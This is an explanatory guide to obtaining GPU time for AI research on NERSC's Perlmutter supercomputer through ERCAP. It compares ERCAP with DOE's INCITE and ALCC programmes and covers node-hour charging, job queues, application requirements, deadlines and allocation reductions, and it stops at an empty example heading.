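# Getting AI research time on NERSC's Perlmutter through ERCAP, compared with DOE INCITE awards

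## NERSC, Perlmutter and the three ways DOE awards computer time

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) is a supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California. It belongs to the Office of Science, the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that funds basic research. NERSC's main machine, Perlmutter, has 7,168 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI models train and run on. Researchers can use it for free and request time mostly through a yearly review called the Energy Research Computing Allocations Process (ERCAP). The Office of Science decides how much time most projects get.

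DOE also runs two much larger machines for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Both are exascale computers, able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. DOE awards most of their time through a separate programme, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). A third programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), awards time at all three sites. A team with an AI project may be eligible for more than one of these programmes, but a proposal that suits one can have no chance in another, mostly because DOE built each centre for a different purpose.

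### A mission centre and two leadership facilities

NERSC has a lot of users for a centre with one main machine. Farrell (2024), in *Enabling AI for Science at Scale on the Perlmutter Supercomputer*, put the number at about 10,000, working on some 1,000 projects. In March 2026, NERSC's director, Sudip Dosanjh, cited more than 11,000 users in a news release from Berkeley Lab (2026).

NERSC has so many users because it is the "mission" computing centre of the Office of Science. It exists to give the research that the office already funds whatever amount and scale of computing it needs. NERSC gives priority to projects with Office of Science funding, according to its *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*. Other researchers may apply if they can show that their work would be of interest to one of the office's programmes.

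The "leadership computing facilities" at Oak Ridge and Argonne have a narrower purpose. They are for capability computing, which is work that needs a large fraction of a top machine at once and cannot run on a smaller one. OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), the current call from the Oak Ridge facility, requires applicants to show that they need leadership-class machines and can use them. INCITE does not select proposals for their relevance to DOE's mission, which matters a great deal at NERSC.

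DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* says the policy aims to support projects critical to the office's mission and to give substantial amounts of time to a small number of high-impact projects chosen through peer review. (ASCR is Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the Office of Science programme that runs the computing facilities.) The page also gives award counts for 2015. ERCAP made 634 awards that year, averaging 3.8 million core-hours, while INCITE made 56, averaging 104 million, or about 27 times as much each. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. The ratio is only rough because cores differ from machine to machine, and DOE's centres have since dropped the unit for awards like these. Both centres' current rules still point to a pattern of many small awards at NERSC and a few large ones at the leadership facilities.

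### Perlmutter in numbers

Perlmutter is a Cray EX system from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). It is named after Saul Perlmutter, a Berkeley Lab astrophysicist and long-time NERSC user who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. The system entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 5 in 2021 and ranked number 19 by November 2024. In its slides, NERSC (2025) describes Perlmutter as the first major GPU resource for the broad Office of Science community, which is a large part of why it matters for AI.

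Like other supercomputers, Perlmutter is a collection of separate computers, called nodes, on a fast network. The two main kinds are GPU nodes, which have four NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, and CPU nodes, which have only conventional processors. The GPU nodes come in two versions with different amounts of memory per GPU. The figures below come from NERSC's *Perlmutter Architecture*, except the totals per node, which are calculated from them.

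| | GPU nodes, 40 GB version | GPU nodes, 80 GB version | CPU-only nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 1,536 | 256 | 3,072 |
| GPUs per node | 4 A100s | 4 A100s | none |
| GPU memory per node | 160 GB | 320 GB | none |
| CPUs per node (64 cores each) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Main memory per node | 256 GB | 256 GB | 512 GB |
| Network adapters per node | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Only one GPU node in seven has 80 GB GPUs, so these nodes are scarce for AI work. A model too big for 160 GB of GPU memory may still fit on one of them, which avoids splitting it across several nodes. The 80 GB GPUs read their memory about 30% faster (2,039 gigabytes a second against 1,555).

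Splitting a model across nodes slows it down because data moves more slowly between nodes than within them. Inside a node, each pair of GPUs has four direct links that together move 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. Between nodes, traffic goes through network adapters, one per GPU, at 25 gigabytes a second each. The network is HPE's Slingshot 11, arranged in a layout called a dragonfly. Every switch in a group connects directly to every other switch in that group, and optical cables join the groups, so a message never needs more than three hops between switches.

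Perlmutter's GPUs have a peak speed of 69.5 petaflops (million billion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, the precision that physical simulations tend to need. The CPU-only nodes add 15.4 petaflops. AI training can use lower precision, at which the GPUs are much faster. Each A100 peaks at about 312 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 2.2 exaflops across all 7,168. No real job gets near that figure, but the GPUs' 16-bit speed still makes Perlmutter a serious machine for AI, even though it is well below exascale by the usual 64-bit measure.

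Running jobs read and write their data on Perlmutter's scratch file system, 44 petabytes of flash storage that can deliver 7.8 terabytes a second. For longer-term storage, NERSC has a 130-petabyte Community File System, which project members share, and a 300-petabyte archive, largely on tape.

Some older sources give Perlmutter 1,536 GPU nodes instead of 1,792. That figure was correct for the first phase, which arrived in spring 2021 and had only 40 GB GPUs, according to slides from NERSC (2021). An old copy of NERSC's documentation shows that the centre then expected the finished system to have the same number of GPU nodes, but it later added 256 nodes with 80 GB GPUs. These counts fit the cabinet size of 128 GPU nodes, since the first phase's twelve cabinets hold 1,536 and the later nodes would fill exactly two more. Scratch storage has also grown, from 35 petabytes in 2021 to 44, although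 the smaller figure still appeared in NERSC's slides in 2025.

### Node hours and allocations

NERSC awards and charges for time in node hours. A node hour is one node used for one hour, so a job that holds 16 GPU nodes for a full day uses 384 node hours. One GPU node hour provides four GPU-hours, a useful conversion when comparing an award with a cloud provider's prices. The charge for a job also depends on its quality of service (QOS), the category that sets its priority and charge rate.

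The GPU nodes cannot supply more than a fixed number of these in a year:

1,792 nodes × 8,760 hours = 15,697,920 node hours

That is about 15.7 million GPU node hours, or 62.8 million GPU-hours. The same calculation for the CPU-only nodes gives about 26.9 million node hours. If NERSC's roughly 1,000 projects split the GPU nodes evenly, each would get about 15,700 node hours, enough to run almost two nodes around the clock. The actual split is uneven, and many projects want mainly CPU time, but each would get little GPU time if they all wanted to train large models.

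An allocation gives a project a number of node hours and a storage quota. Each job uses some of the node hours, and when none are left, the project can no longer charge jobs to the allocation. CPU and GPU node hours are separate, and a project cannot use either kind on the other's nodes. Allocations last for an allocation year (AY). According to NERSC's call for proposals, AY 2026 runs from 21 January 2026 to 19 January 2027.

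### ERCAP, ALCC and INCITE

ERCAP is both the application form and the review that follows. Most requests fall into a class called DOE Mission Science. The applicant picks an Office of Science programme, such as High Energy Physics or Fusion Energy Sciences, and that programme's managers decide the award. Each programme has its own pool of node hours, according to NERSC's *ERCAP 2026 Guidance*, so a project competes only with others in its own field. Applicants also use the form to request time from the Director's Reserve, a smaller share that NERSC itself awards. NERSC uses part of it for starter awards of up to 250 CPU node hours for newcomers and classes.

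ASCR runs ALCC, which is separate from the ERCAP form. ALCC favours risky projects with a high possible payoff in areas that matter to DOE, and tries to bring new groups onto large machines. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27 offers time on Frontier, Aurora, Perlmutter and Polaris, a smaller GPU machine at Argonne. The ALCC year runs from July to June, unlike NERSC's. The call steers anyone who wants a very large allocation to INCITE.

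INCITE is the main way to get computer time on Frontier and Aurora. It is open to researchers in universities, government laboratories and industry, and it awards up to 60% of the node hours available on the two machines. It does not award time on Perlmutter, so teams that want to use Perlmutter have to apply through ERCAP or ALCC.

| Programme | Share of Perlmutter | Share of Frontier and Aurora | Who awards the time |
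|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Mission Science (through ERCAP) | 80% | none | Office of Science programme managers |
| INCITE | none | up to 60% | the leadership facilities |
| ALCC | 10% | 10–30% | ASCR, with managers from across DOE |
| The centre's own reserve | 10% | 10% | each centre |

The 80/10/10 split at NERSC still appears to hold. NERSC and the Office of Science both publish it, and the node hours on offer roughly match it. For AY 2025, NERSC listed about 11.8 million GPU node hours for the Mission Science programmes. If that was 80% of the total, the total was about 14.8 million, or roughly 94% of the 15.7 million ceiling (slightly less, since AY 2025 ran six days longer than a calendar year). That is about the gap to expect from maintenance and breakdowns. ALCC's 1.25 million GPU node hours on Perlmutter for 2026–27 are between 8% and 9% of the same total, slightly below its nominal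 10%, so the percentages are best read as targets.

The machines also differ greatly in size, which percentages don't show. ALCC expects to have 20 million node hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora in 2026–27. Either figure is more than all of Perlmutter's GPU nodes could deliver in a year, even though ALCC gets a smaller share of both machines than INCITE does. A node hour represents a different amount of computing on each machine because the nodes have different GPUs, but no reasonable conversion would close the gap.

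### Doudna, Perlmutter's successor

Perlmutter is near the end of its time as NERSC's flagship. Its successor, formerly known as NERSC-10, is Doudna, named after the Berkeley biochemist Jennifer Doudna. Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the contract with Dell Technologies in May 2025, and Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025) gave 2026 as the due date. The machine will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which is several generations newer than the A100. Berkeley Lab expects Doudna's storage to be up to five times faster than the current system's.

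In January 2026 NERSC received Cech, a small early-access system for Doudna with 144 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. NERSC and Dell are using it to rehearse Doudna's installation and test its software. Berkeley Lab said in March that users had no immediate opportunity to access Cech. After testing, Cech is to support the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI initiative.

In the same release, Berkeley Lab said the full system would be deployed in late 2026. At the end of June, *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) still described Doudna as a future machine, and in July NERSC's documentation listed Perlmutter as the centre's only computing system. A machine of this size usually needs months of testing after delivery before ordinary projects can run on it. All the computing time NERSC offered for AY 2026 is on Perlmutter, so the work proposed in a request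 has to suit its A100 GPUs.

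## AI work on Perlmutter: who runs it, how it uses the GPUs and what it costs

More than 1,000 people use deep-learning software at NERSC, although simulations probably still take most of Perlmutter's GPU time. NERSC charges AI jobs at the same rates as other jobs. Those rates depend heavily on the number of nodes and the QOS, and the charge for the same training run can be more than three times as high in one QOS as in another.

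### Who uses AI at NERSC

NERSC has surveyed its users about machine learning every two years since 2018. The 2024 survey went to all users and drew more than 200 responses (Farrell, Subramanian and Bhimji, 2024, *AI Software Usage at NERSC*). Of the respondents, 37% said they already had AI "in production" for science. The answers had shifted somewhat towards mature applications since 2022, but a lot of the work was still research and development. Harrington (2024) presented the preliminary results in *AI for Science at NERSC* and found no dominant use.

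Most of the uses in the survey involved training a model from scratch, which usually takes far more computing than adapting an existing one. Most used architectures other than transformers, the design behind large language models, although transformers and pretrained models were becoming more common. Respondents wanted more computing resources, more complete software stacks, guidance on deploying models and training for beginners.

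Only about 2% of NERSC's users replied, and those who work with AI were probably more likely to reply. The answers also cover work on machines outside NERSC. The 37% figure therefore can't be applied to NERSC's users in general, or to Perlmutter.

NERSC's software logs are better evidence of how many people use AI. The centre records which libraries its users' Python programs load, including those that users installed themselves. Between May and November 2024, more than 1,000 people used PyTorch, which was twice as popular as TensorFlow, the other main deep-learning library. Use of JAX, a newer alternative, was rising fast. According to Farrell and colleagues, the number of users in these logs had grown more than thirtyfold since 2017, and many jobs were splitting training across several GPUs.

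The logs miss some jobs, including those that hit their time limit. Long training runs often hit it, so the logs may undercount them. The logs also count a student who loads PyTorch once the same as a team that trains models for weeks.

The word "learning" now appears in the descriptions of about 32% of NERSC's projects, up from 4% in 2018, according to *Inside NERSC at Berkeley Lab* (Wolf, 2026), a blog post from ClearML, whose software NERSC uses. With 1,303 projects in 2025, that would be more than 400. Some of them may use AI for only a small part of their work.

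One of the heavier users is David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. His team has used 1.5 million GPU-hours on Perlmutter since 2021, according to DOE Office of Science's *National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC)*. That is 375,000 GPU node hours in the units NERSC charges, equivalent to running every GPU in the machine for almost nine days, and few AI projects will need nearly as much. The work includes his latest AI tools for predicting protein structures and has contributed to at least eight major papers.

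### How much GPU time goes to AI

Counts of users and projects don't show how many node hours AI uses. In 2017, before Perlmutter, the main machine-learning libraries accounted for less than 0.3% of NERSC's workload, according to NERSC's *N10 Workload Analysis*. The share has certainly risen since then, but there is little evidence of how much.

The best estimate of how much of Perlmutter's work is AI comes from Cankur's University of Maryland doctoral thesis, *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026). Cankur matched job records from August to December 2023 with readings that NERSC takes from every GPU every 10 seconds, and labelled a job as machine learning if its launch command contained any of 18 keywords, such as "pytorch", "training" or "bert". Only 2.62% of jobs met this test. The numbers on Cankur's charts add up to 253 machine-learning jobs out of 9,652,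 which used about 14% of the GPU-hours. They averaged about 118 GPU-hours each, against 20 for the other jobs.

That 14% is a rough figure. The charts cover about 214,000 GPU-hours, only around 1% of what Perlmutter's GPUs could have supplied over those months. The keywords would miss a training job launched as "run.py" and could count an ordinary analysis as AI because it has "detection" in its name. The comparison appeared in *Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter*, a preprint by Cankur, Austin and Bhatele (2025), but the published paper that grew out of it uses newer data and omits the comparison.

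The thesis's main measure of how busy the GPUs were is utilisation, the share of time in which a GPU was running at least one piece of code. About 41% of the machine-learning jobs averaged 70% or more, compared with about 4% of other jobs. Another 30% of the machine-learning jobs averaged below 10%, which Cankur suggests may be tuning runs and small experiments. The jobs that averaged 70% or more used about three quarters of all machine-learning GPU-hours. A job with high utilisation may still be inefficient, because a GPU counts as busy even if the code uses only a small part of the chip.

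### Job sizes and GPU memory

Two other studies of Perlmutter's GPUs have larger samples but don't separate AI from simulation. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 118,276 jobs from July 2024, all in the regular QOS. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) covers 75,703 jobs from March 2025.

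In the July 2024 data, 80% of jobs ran on a single node, but together they used only 18% of the node hours. The 2.6% of jobs that ran longer than 12 hours used 27% of the node hours. Only 0.15% of jobs used more than 128 nodes.

Sencan and colleagues found that 37% of jobs never used more than 15% of their GPU memory, and only 16% ever reached 75%. The processors were much busier, with 63% of jobs reaching at least 75% utilisation at some point. These figures are peaks, so average use was lower.

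Even users who ask for extra memory often don't need it. In March 2025, 2,947 jobs requested the scarce GPUs with 80 GB of memory. Cankur and colleagues found that 55% of these jobs never used more than 40 GB and should have fitted on a 40 GB GPU. Another 17% used at least 90% of the 80 GB, so some jobs did need the larger GPUs. A short test run that records peak memory is enough to show which size a job needs. A job that can run on either kind of node has seven times as many nodes available as one limited to 80 GB GPUs.

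The low memory use may reflect simulation jobs more than AI jobs. VASP, a program that simulates materials, is a major part of Perlmutter's GPU workload. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) reports that only the top 5% of VASP jobs from March 2025 used more than about a third of GPU memory. Training a large neural network can need more memory because the GPUs have to hold the model, its intermediate results and the data the training method needs to update it.

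### Numerical precision and memory speed

The numerical precision of Perlmutter's calculations also hints at its workload, since AI training can use lower precision than most simulations. In *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues sampled the 40 GB GPUs once a second throughout July 2024, covering more than 135,000 jobs and 650 applications. They estimated that about two thirds of floating-point operations were 64-bit, about a third were 32-bit and 0.5% were 16-bit.

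The 16-bit figure probably understates AI use. AI training does most of its 16-bit arithmetic on the A100's tensor cores, its units for multiplying matrices, and the readings show when those units are active but not at what precision. Austin and colleagues assumed that nearly all tensor-core activity was 64-bit, partly because they saw so little 16-bit work on the GPU's ordinary units. They had to drop that assumption for DeepCAM, a neural network they ran as a benchmark. An A100's tensor cores are 16 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit, so the figure could miss a lot of AI arithmetic even if only a small amount of activity was misclassified.

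The March 2025 data support the same conclusion. About 9% of jobs used the tensor cores with no significant 64-bit activity, as expected of deep learning. A few jobs with very light GPU use could also fit that pattern.

Both studies also examined whether jobs were limited by calculation or by how fast the GPU could read and write its memory. This is separate from how much memory a job fills, since a job can use a tenth of the memory and still spend most of its time waiting for data from it.

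Austin and colleagues classed 46% of their samples as limited by memory speed, while Cankur and colleagues classed 81% of jobs that way. One reason for the gap is that the first figure counts moments of GPU time and combines all precisions, while the second counts whole jobs and covers only 64-bit arithmetic. Neither figure is a good guide to an AI job. In the DeepCAM benchmark, calculation limited the tensor-core work and memory speed limited the rest, so a training run may hit both limits. If memory speed is the main limit, the 80 GB GPUs may be worth requesting even for a model that fits in 40 GB, because their memory is faster and NERSC charges the same for them.

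### How NERSC charges for a job

NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* gives the formula:

charge = hours × nodes × QOS factor × charge factor

The charge factor accounts for differences between machines. It is 1 for both kinds of node on Perlmutter, so the charge depends only on the other three terms. The hours term is the time the job ran, so a job that requests 48 hours and finishes in 30 is charged for 30. The node count includes every node the job reserved, even those it didn't use.

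These are the main choices for GPU jobs:

| QOS | Largest job | Charge per node hour | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | no limit | 1, or 0.5 on 128 or more nodes | medium |
| Shared | 2 GPUs | 0.25 for each GPU | medium |
| Preempt | 128 nodes | 1 for the first two hours, then 0.25 | medium |
| Premium | no limit | 2, rising to 4 | high |
| Overrun | no limit | 0 | very low |

The regular QOS is the standard choice for production work. It gives each job whole nodes, so a program that runs on one GPU is still charged for four. Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of jobs with four GPUs never used three of them. In the shared QOS, a job on one GPU is charged a quarter as much.

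Preempt is for jobs that can survive an interruption. NERSC guarantees the first two hours and may stop the job at any time after that. Every job must request at least two hours and is charged for at least two, so preempt is a poor choice for short tests.

Premium jobs are for urgent work and need the permission of the project's principal investigator. Their charge factor is 2 until the project has spent 20% of its allocation on premium jobs, and 4 after that. They get no discounts, and a user can have only five in the queue at once.

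Jobs submitted without a QOS go to debug, which stops them after 30 minutes and allows at most eight nodes. NERSC charges debug jobs at the same rate as regular ones and prohibits production runs in debug. For testing code by hand, users can get up to four nodes for four hours at high priority through the interactive QOS.

### The 48-hour limit and checkpoints

None of the five main choices lets a job run for more than 48 hours. A training run that needs ten days has to be split into at least five jobs, each starting where the last one stopped. To resume, the program needs saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model, the state of the training method and its position in the data.

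When a job is interrupted, it loses the work done since its last checkpoint. A regular job on 64 nodes can lose up to 64 node hours in a crash if it saves every hour, or about 11 if it saves every ten minutes. Saving also takes time, especially for large models, so the best interval depends on how long each save takes. NERSC charges for both the lost time and the time spent repeating the work.

Before submitting a long job, a team should test that its program can restart after an interruption. NERSC's *Choosing a QOS for Your Job* directs users to the preempt QOS if their work can tolerate interruption, so a program that restarts reliably also lets them run large jobs at the lowest charge rate.

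### What 10,000 GPU node hours buy

Projects accepted under NERSC's 2026 AI for Science call start with up to 10,000 GPU node-hours, or 40,000 GPU-hours. The table shows how many complete 48-hour jobs a project could run with that time.

| 48-hour job | Charge in GPU node hours | Jobs from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, shared | 12 | 833 |
| 64 nodes, regular | 3,072 | 3 |
| 127 nodes, regular | 6,096 | 1 |
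| 128 nodes, regular | 3,072 | 3 |
| 64 nodes, premium at factor 2 | 6,144 | 1 |
| 64 nodes, preempt, never interrupted | 864 | 11 |
| 128 nodes, preempt, never interrupted | 1,728 | 5 |

In regular, adding one node to a 127-node job almost halves its cost, because NERSC takes 50% off at 128:

127 nodes × 48 hours × 1 = 6,096

128 nodes × 48 hours × 0.5 = 3,072

With the discount, an hour on 128 nodes uses as much of the allocation as an hour on 64. Any regular job on 65 to 127 nodes uses more per hour than it would on 128, so there is little reason to choose a size in that range if the program can use the extra nodes. A training run that finishes even slightly sooner on 128 nodes than on 64 uses less of the allocation overall.

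A 128-node job may not finish sooner than a smaller one, since coordinating its 512 GPUs takes time. In the March 2025 data, average GPU utilisation was highest, at 47–48%, for jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs. Median utilisation dropped to about 20% for the largest jobs. A half-hour test at each size would show whether the extra nodes help. NERSC would charge 32 node hours for each test, compared with 3,072 for the full run.

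Preempt is cheaper still. For 64 nodes, the calculation is:

(64 nodes × 2 hours × 1) + (64 nodes × 46 hours × 0.25) = 128 + 736 = 864

That is 28% of the regular charge. At that rate, 10,000 charged node hours would cover more than 35,000 hours of actual node time. One example in NERSC's guide applies the preempt discount from the first hour, which would reduce the charge for this job to 768. The guide's table and NERSC's usage policy both list the full rate for the first two hours, so 864 is the safer figure.

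Interruptions could increase the charge for a preempt job. A job submitted with the "--requeue" option can return to the queue automatically, but NERSC's published rules don't specify whether it is then charged the full rate for another two hours. If so, each restart adds 96 node hours to the charge for the 64-node job. Three restarts would bring the total to 1,152 node hours, still well under half the regular charge, plus the time to repeat any work since the last checkpoint. Even if NERSC stopped the job every two hours, the charge for the 48 hours would only rise to the regular 3,072 node hours. A team planning to rely on preempt should ask NERSC how it charges for restarts and allow extra time in its schedule.

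A project that runs out of node hours can keep running jobs for free in overrun. These jobs have the lowest priority, and NERSC can stop them after two hours to make room for other work. They are useful for finishing a few extra experiments, but a project can't count on them to meet a deadline. A member who has used up a personal share can't switch to overrun while the project still has hours left, but the principal investigator can give that person a larger share.

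## Applying for Perlmutter time through ERCAP

NERSC and the Office of Science programmes award most of Perlmutter's time before the allocation year starts in January, so the best time to submit an ERCAP request is the autumn before.

### Who can apply

Anyone may apply, but researchers without Office of Science funding have lower priority. NERSC warns in its guide to the form that only some programmes give time to research that DOE doesn't fund. The guide doesn't name these programmes, so an applicant without DOE funding should ask a programme's allocation manager before writing a request. NERSC's *DOE Office of Science Programs and Allocation Managers* lists their contact details.

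The project's principal investigator (PI) is responsible for the request and needs a NERSC account to open the form. New PIs have to apply for the account separately, so it's best not to leave this until the last week. PIs can name colleagues as "authorized preparers" to help with the form.

Some researchers don't need to apply for their own allocation. According to NERSC's *Accounts*, a user needs only an account and access to a project that has an allocation, so joining a collaborator's project may be enough. The new work has to fit that project's description, because every PI agrees to monitor whether the project's usage matches it.

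### Project classes

The form offers four classes. NERSC advises applicants to choose DOE Mission Science unless they know that another one applies.

| Class | Intended for | Maximum award | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Mission Science | Research of interest to an Office of Science programme | None published | Programme managers |
| Exploratory | Trying out NERSC, or developing and adapting code | 250 node hours | NERSC, after consulting programme managers |
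| Education | Courses in high-performance computing | 250 CPU node hours | NERSC |
| Director's Reserve | Projects that answer a NERSC call or have a prior arrangement with the centre | Depends on the call | NERSC |

It isn't clear whether an Exploratory award can include GPU time. NERSC gives the maximum as 250 node hours in its guide to the form, without specifying CPU or GPU, but specifies CPU node hours on its eligibility page. An AI team should ask NERSC's allocations staff before planning a pilot around one of these awards, because CPU hours can't be used on the GPU nodes. If GPU time is available, 250 node hours would run one GPU in the shared QOS for almost six weeks.

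An Exploratory request can also help an applicant find out whether DOE programme managers are interested in the project. Before making the award, NERSC consults them about how likely the project is to get a Mission Science award later, so the applicant must name a programme even for this small amount of time.

### What the form asks for

The form asks for a summary of the research for the general public, at about the level of *Scientific American*, and a more technical description for the DOE managers. Most text boxes hold 4,000 characters, and many allow another 4,000 to overflow. The form has no character counter, so applicants should check a PDF of the request for missing text before they submit it. They can't edit a submitted request unless NERSC releases it back to them.

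Applicants without Office of Science funding must also explain, in two or three sentences, how their project relates to one programme's mission statement. Reviewers judge the request partly on this fit, so these sentences may matter more than anything else the applicant writes. A general claim that AI will speed up science would be weak because it could apply to almost any AI project. NERSC asks applicants to put the project's wider importance in the project description instead.

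Applicants for GPU time must describe how ready their code is to run on GPUs. A team that already trains models in PyTorch should find this easy, but it helps to specify which GPUs the team has used and how well training speeds up on more than one node. On the form, applicants also describe the project's five most important codes and list any large awards of computer time elsewhere, including INCITE awards.

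Reviewers use the applicant's explanation of the hours to decide whether the request is a reasonable size. A good estimate is the hours used by a timed test, multiplied by the number of runs and adjusted for NERSC's charging rules. A 64-node, 48-hour job in preempt is charged 28% of the regular amount if nothing interrupts it, so a team that ignores the discount could request more than three times the hours it needs.

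Storage needs a similar justification. Each project gets 20 terabytes on the Community File System by default, and programme managers review requests for more.

Applicants also state on the form what share of the project's hours they will use in each quarter, either by accepting an even 25% split or by entering their own figures. Realistic figures matter because NERSC later uses them to decide which projects lose time.

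### Data and publication rules

NERSC supports only open research that applicants intend to publish in open scientific journals, and it doesn't allow "purely proprietary" research. An older version of NERSC's guide ruled out proprietary research without the word "purely", so the current rule may leave some room for work with a commercial partner. A company that wants to publish a paper but keep its trained model private should ask NERSC whether this is allowed before applying.

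The centre also prohibits the following kinds of data:

- classified or controlled military or defence information
- export-controlled information, including anything under the US arms-trade rules known as ITAR
- personally identifiable information
- protected health information

The applicant must attest that the project follows these rules or request an exception and explain why the project needs one. For AI projects, the ban on personal information is probably the easiest rule to break by accident. Text collected from the web often contains names and contact details, and the form has no stated exemption for public information. A team that plans to train on such text should raise this in its request.

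Applications for projects that involve human subjects must include either approval from an institutional review board (the committee that checks research ethics) or the board's decision that the project doesn't need approval. They must also describe the type and source of the data.

### How programme managers decide

The form shows an alert if a request exceeds 10% of the chosen programme's pool. The table uses the pools that NERSC published for AY 2025.

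| Programme | GPU node hours in pool | Alert above |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) | 346,200 | 34,620 |
| Biological and Environmental Research: biological systems | 337,500 | 33,750 |
| Biological and Environmental Research: earth and environmental systems | 1,462,700 | 146,270 |
| Basic Energy Sciences: chemistry, geosciences and biosciences | 2,227,700 | 222,770 |
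| Basic Energy Sciences: materials sciences and engineering | 1,903,100 | 190,310 |
| Basic Energy Sciences: scientific user facilities | 400,900 | 40,090 |
| Fusion Energy Sciences | 1,664,400 | 166,440 |
| High Energy Physics | 1,976,800 | 197,680 |
| Nuclear Physics | 1,471,300 | 147,130 |
| Small Business Innovation Research | 58,800 | 5,880 |

The alert is a useful sign that a request is large for its programme, but it isn't a cap. A request for 40,000 GPU node hours would trigger it in ASCR but take less than 2% of the chemistry pool. ASCR is the obvious choice for research on AI methods, but it had less than 3% of the Mission Science GPU time. A team that needs a lot of time to train a chemistry or fusion model should probably apply to the programme for that science. A larger pool doesn't guarantee better odds, since more projects may be competing for it.

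A project's past use may also affect its award. GlueX, a nuclear-physics experiment at Jefferson Lab, received 50,000 CPU node hours and 100 GPU node hours for AY 2026. Austregesilo (2025) told colleagues in *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award* that this was much less than the team had requested. He assumed low use was part of the reason, since the team had used only 86,000 of its 200,000 hours in AY 2025.

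GlueX had used fewer hours partly because it had made its software more efficient, and it had still processed two full years of experimental data. The programme manager gave no explanation in the award letter, so Austregesilo's assumption may be wrong. Still, a team in the same position should say in its renewal request that it did the planned work with fewer hours. It can explain this where the renewal form asks for the past year's accomplishments and publications.

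### When to apply

NERSC has kept to a similar calendar in recent years:

| Step | AY 2025 | AY 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications open | 12 August 2024 | 11 August 2025 |
| Deadline | 7 October 2024 | 6 October 2025 |
| Decisions | Week of 16 December 2024 | Week of 15 December 2025 |
| Allocation year starts | 15 January 2025 | 21 January 2026 |

Both application periods ran from the second Monday in August to the first Monday in October. On that pattern, the AY 2027 deadline would have been 5 October 2026, with decisions in the week of 14 December. Applicants can confirm the exact dates with NERSC. During the AY 2026 application period, the centre also ran online drop-in sessions for help with the form, listed in NERSC's *ERCAP Office Hours*.

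NERSC accepts requests all year, but late applicants compete for whatever time the programmes have left, and near the end of the year NERSC may stop taking new projects. In October 2025, it announced that it would accept no new projects for AY 2025 from 1 November. A team applying at that time of year should select the next allocation year, because the form can offer two years at once.

Projects have to renew every year, in the same application period as new requests. Unused hours probably won't carry over. When AY 2023 ended, only ALCC projects carried time over, according to NERSC. The PI or a project manager must also reactivate each continuing member for the new year.

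### The 2026 AI for Science call

Researchers can also get time for AI work through NERSC's AI for Science call, even if they aren't already NERSC users. Projects that can make effective use of more than the initial 10,000 GPU node hours may receive extra time. NERSC also offers up to 20,000 CPU node hours per project for creating datasets ready for AI training, which it expects teams to make public.

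The call is for teams that know both deep learning and the relevant science and already have proof-of-concept results. A proposal must include:

- the scientific background, objectives, methods and expected impact
- the computing the project needs and a plan for using it
- the team's expertise, specific deliverables and a timeline

NERSC judges proposals on their scientific significance, feasibility and clarity, the team's track record, and their relevance to the missions of NERSC, Berkeley Lab and the Office of Science. It also considers whether the project is ready to use a large amount of computing at scale. A promising idea that has only been tested on one GPU may therefore do badly, even if it would make a sensible Exploratory project.

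Staff will advise teams on running their work efficiently at NERSC, but they generally won't help develop the model. A team without machine-learning experience needs a collaborator who has it.

Proposals submitted by 30 April 2026 received full consideration, and NERSC reviews later ones as they arrive until no time is left to award. All awards end with AY 2026 on 19 January 2027. A project starting in early December 2026 would have to run about nine GPU nodes continuously to use 10,000 node hours at the regular rate by that date. Applying for AY 2027 time would make more sense for most teams.

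### Quarterly reductions

A Mission Science project can lose part of its award if it uses its hours too slowly. NERSC compares each project's use with the quarterly forecast in its request and returns some of the unused time to the programme's reserve, which programme managers can then give to other projects. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains that this keeps Perlmutter busy throughout the year and shortens queues later.

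Many projects start slowly. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of all projects had used less than 8% of their allocation, and more than 20% had used none, according to NERSC (2024). But on 1 April, 7% of projects had already used at least 90% of their initial GPU award.

The 2024 reductions took place on 17 April, 17 July and 16 October. In 2025, the first was on 16 April, as Gerber (2025), in *NERSC Allocations Reductions on April 16, 2025*, reminded users. NERSC changes the dates and amounts every year, so projects need to check the scheme for their own allocation year. The 2024 formula was:

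reduction = 0.5 × (planned use − actual use)

Suppose an AI project has 20,000 GPU node hours and accepts the even forecast, which commits it to using 5,000 in the first quarter. If it spends most of that quarter preparing data and uses only 1,000, it loses 2,000 hours under this formula. With a first-quarter forecast of 5%, it would lose nothing. NERSC applied the formula to CPU and GPU hours separately, so heavy CPU use would not have prevented the loss of GPU hours.

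New projects are exempt for their first 60 days, so one that starts with the allocation year in January is no longer exempt from a reduction in mid-April. Exploratory and Education projects are exempt all year. Director's Reserve projects are also outside this scheme, but NERSC can take time from them at its discretion.

A project that loses time, or is running out because its work is going well, can ask its programme's allocation manager for more hours. The manager can grant time recovered from slower projects.

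### Example: a university group without DOE funding

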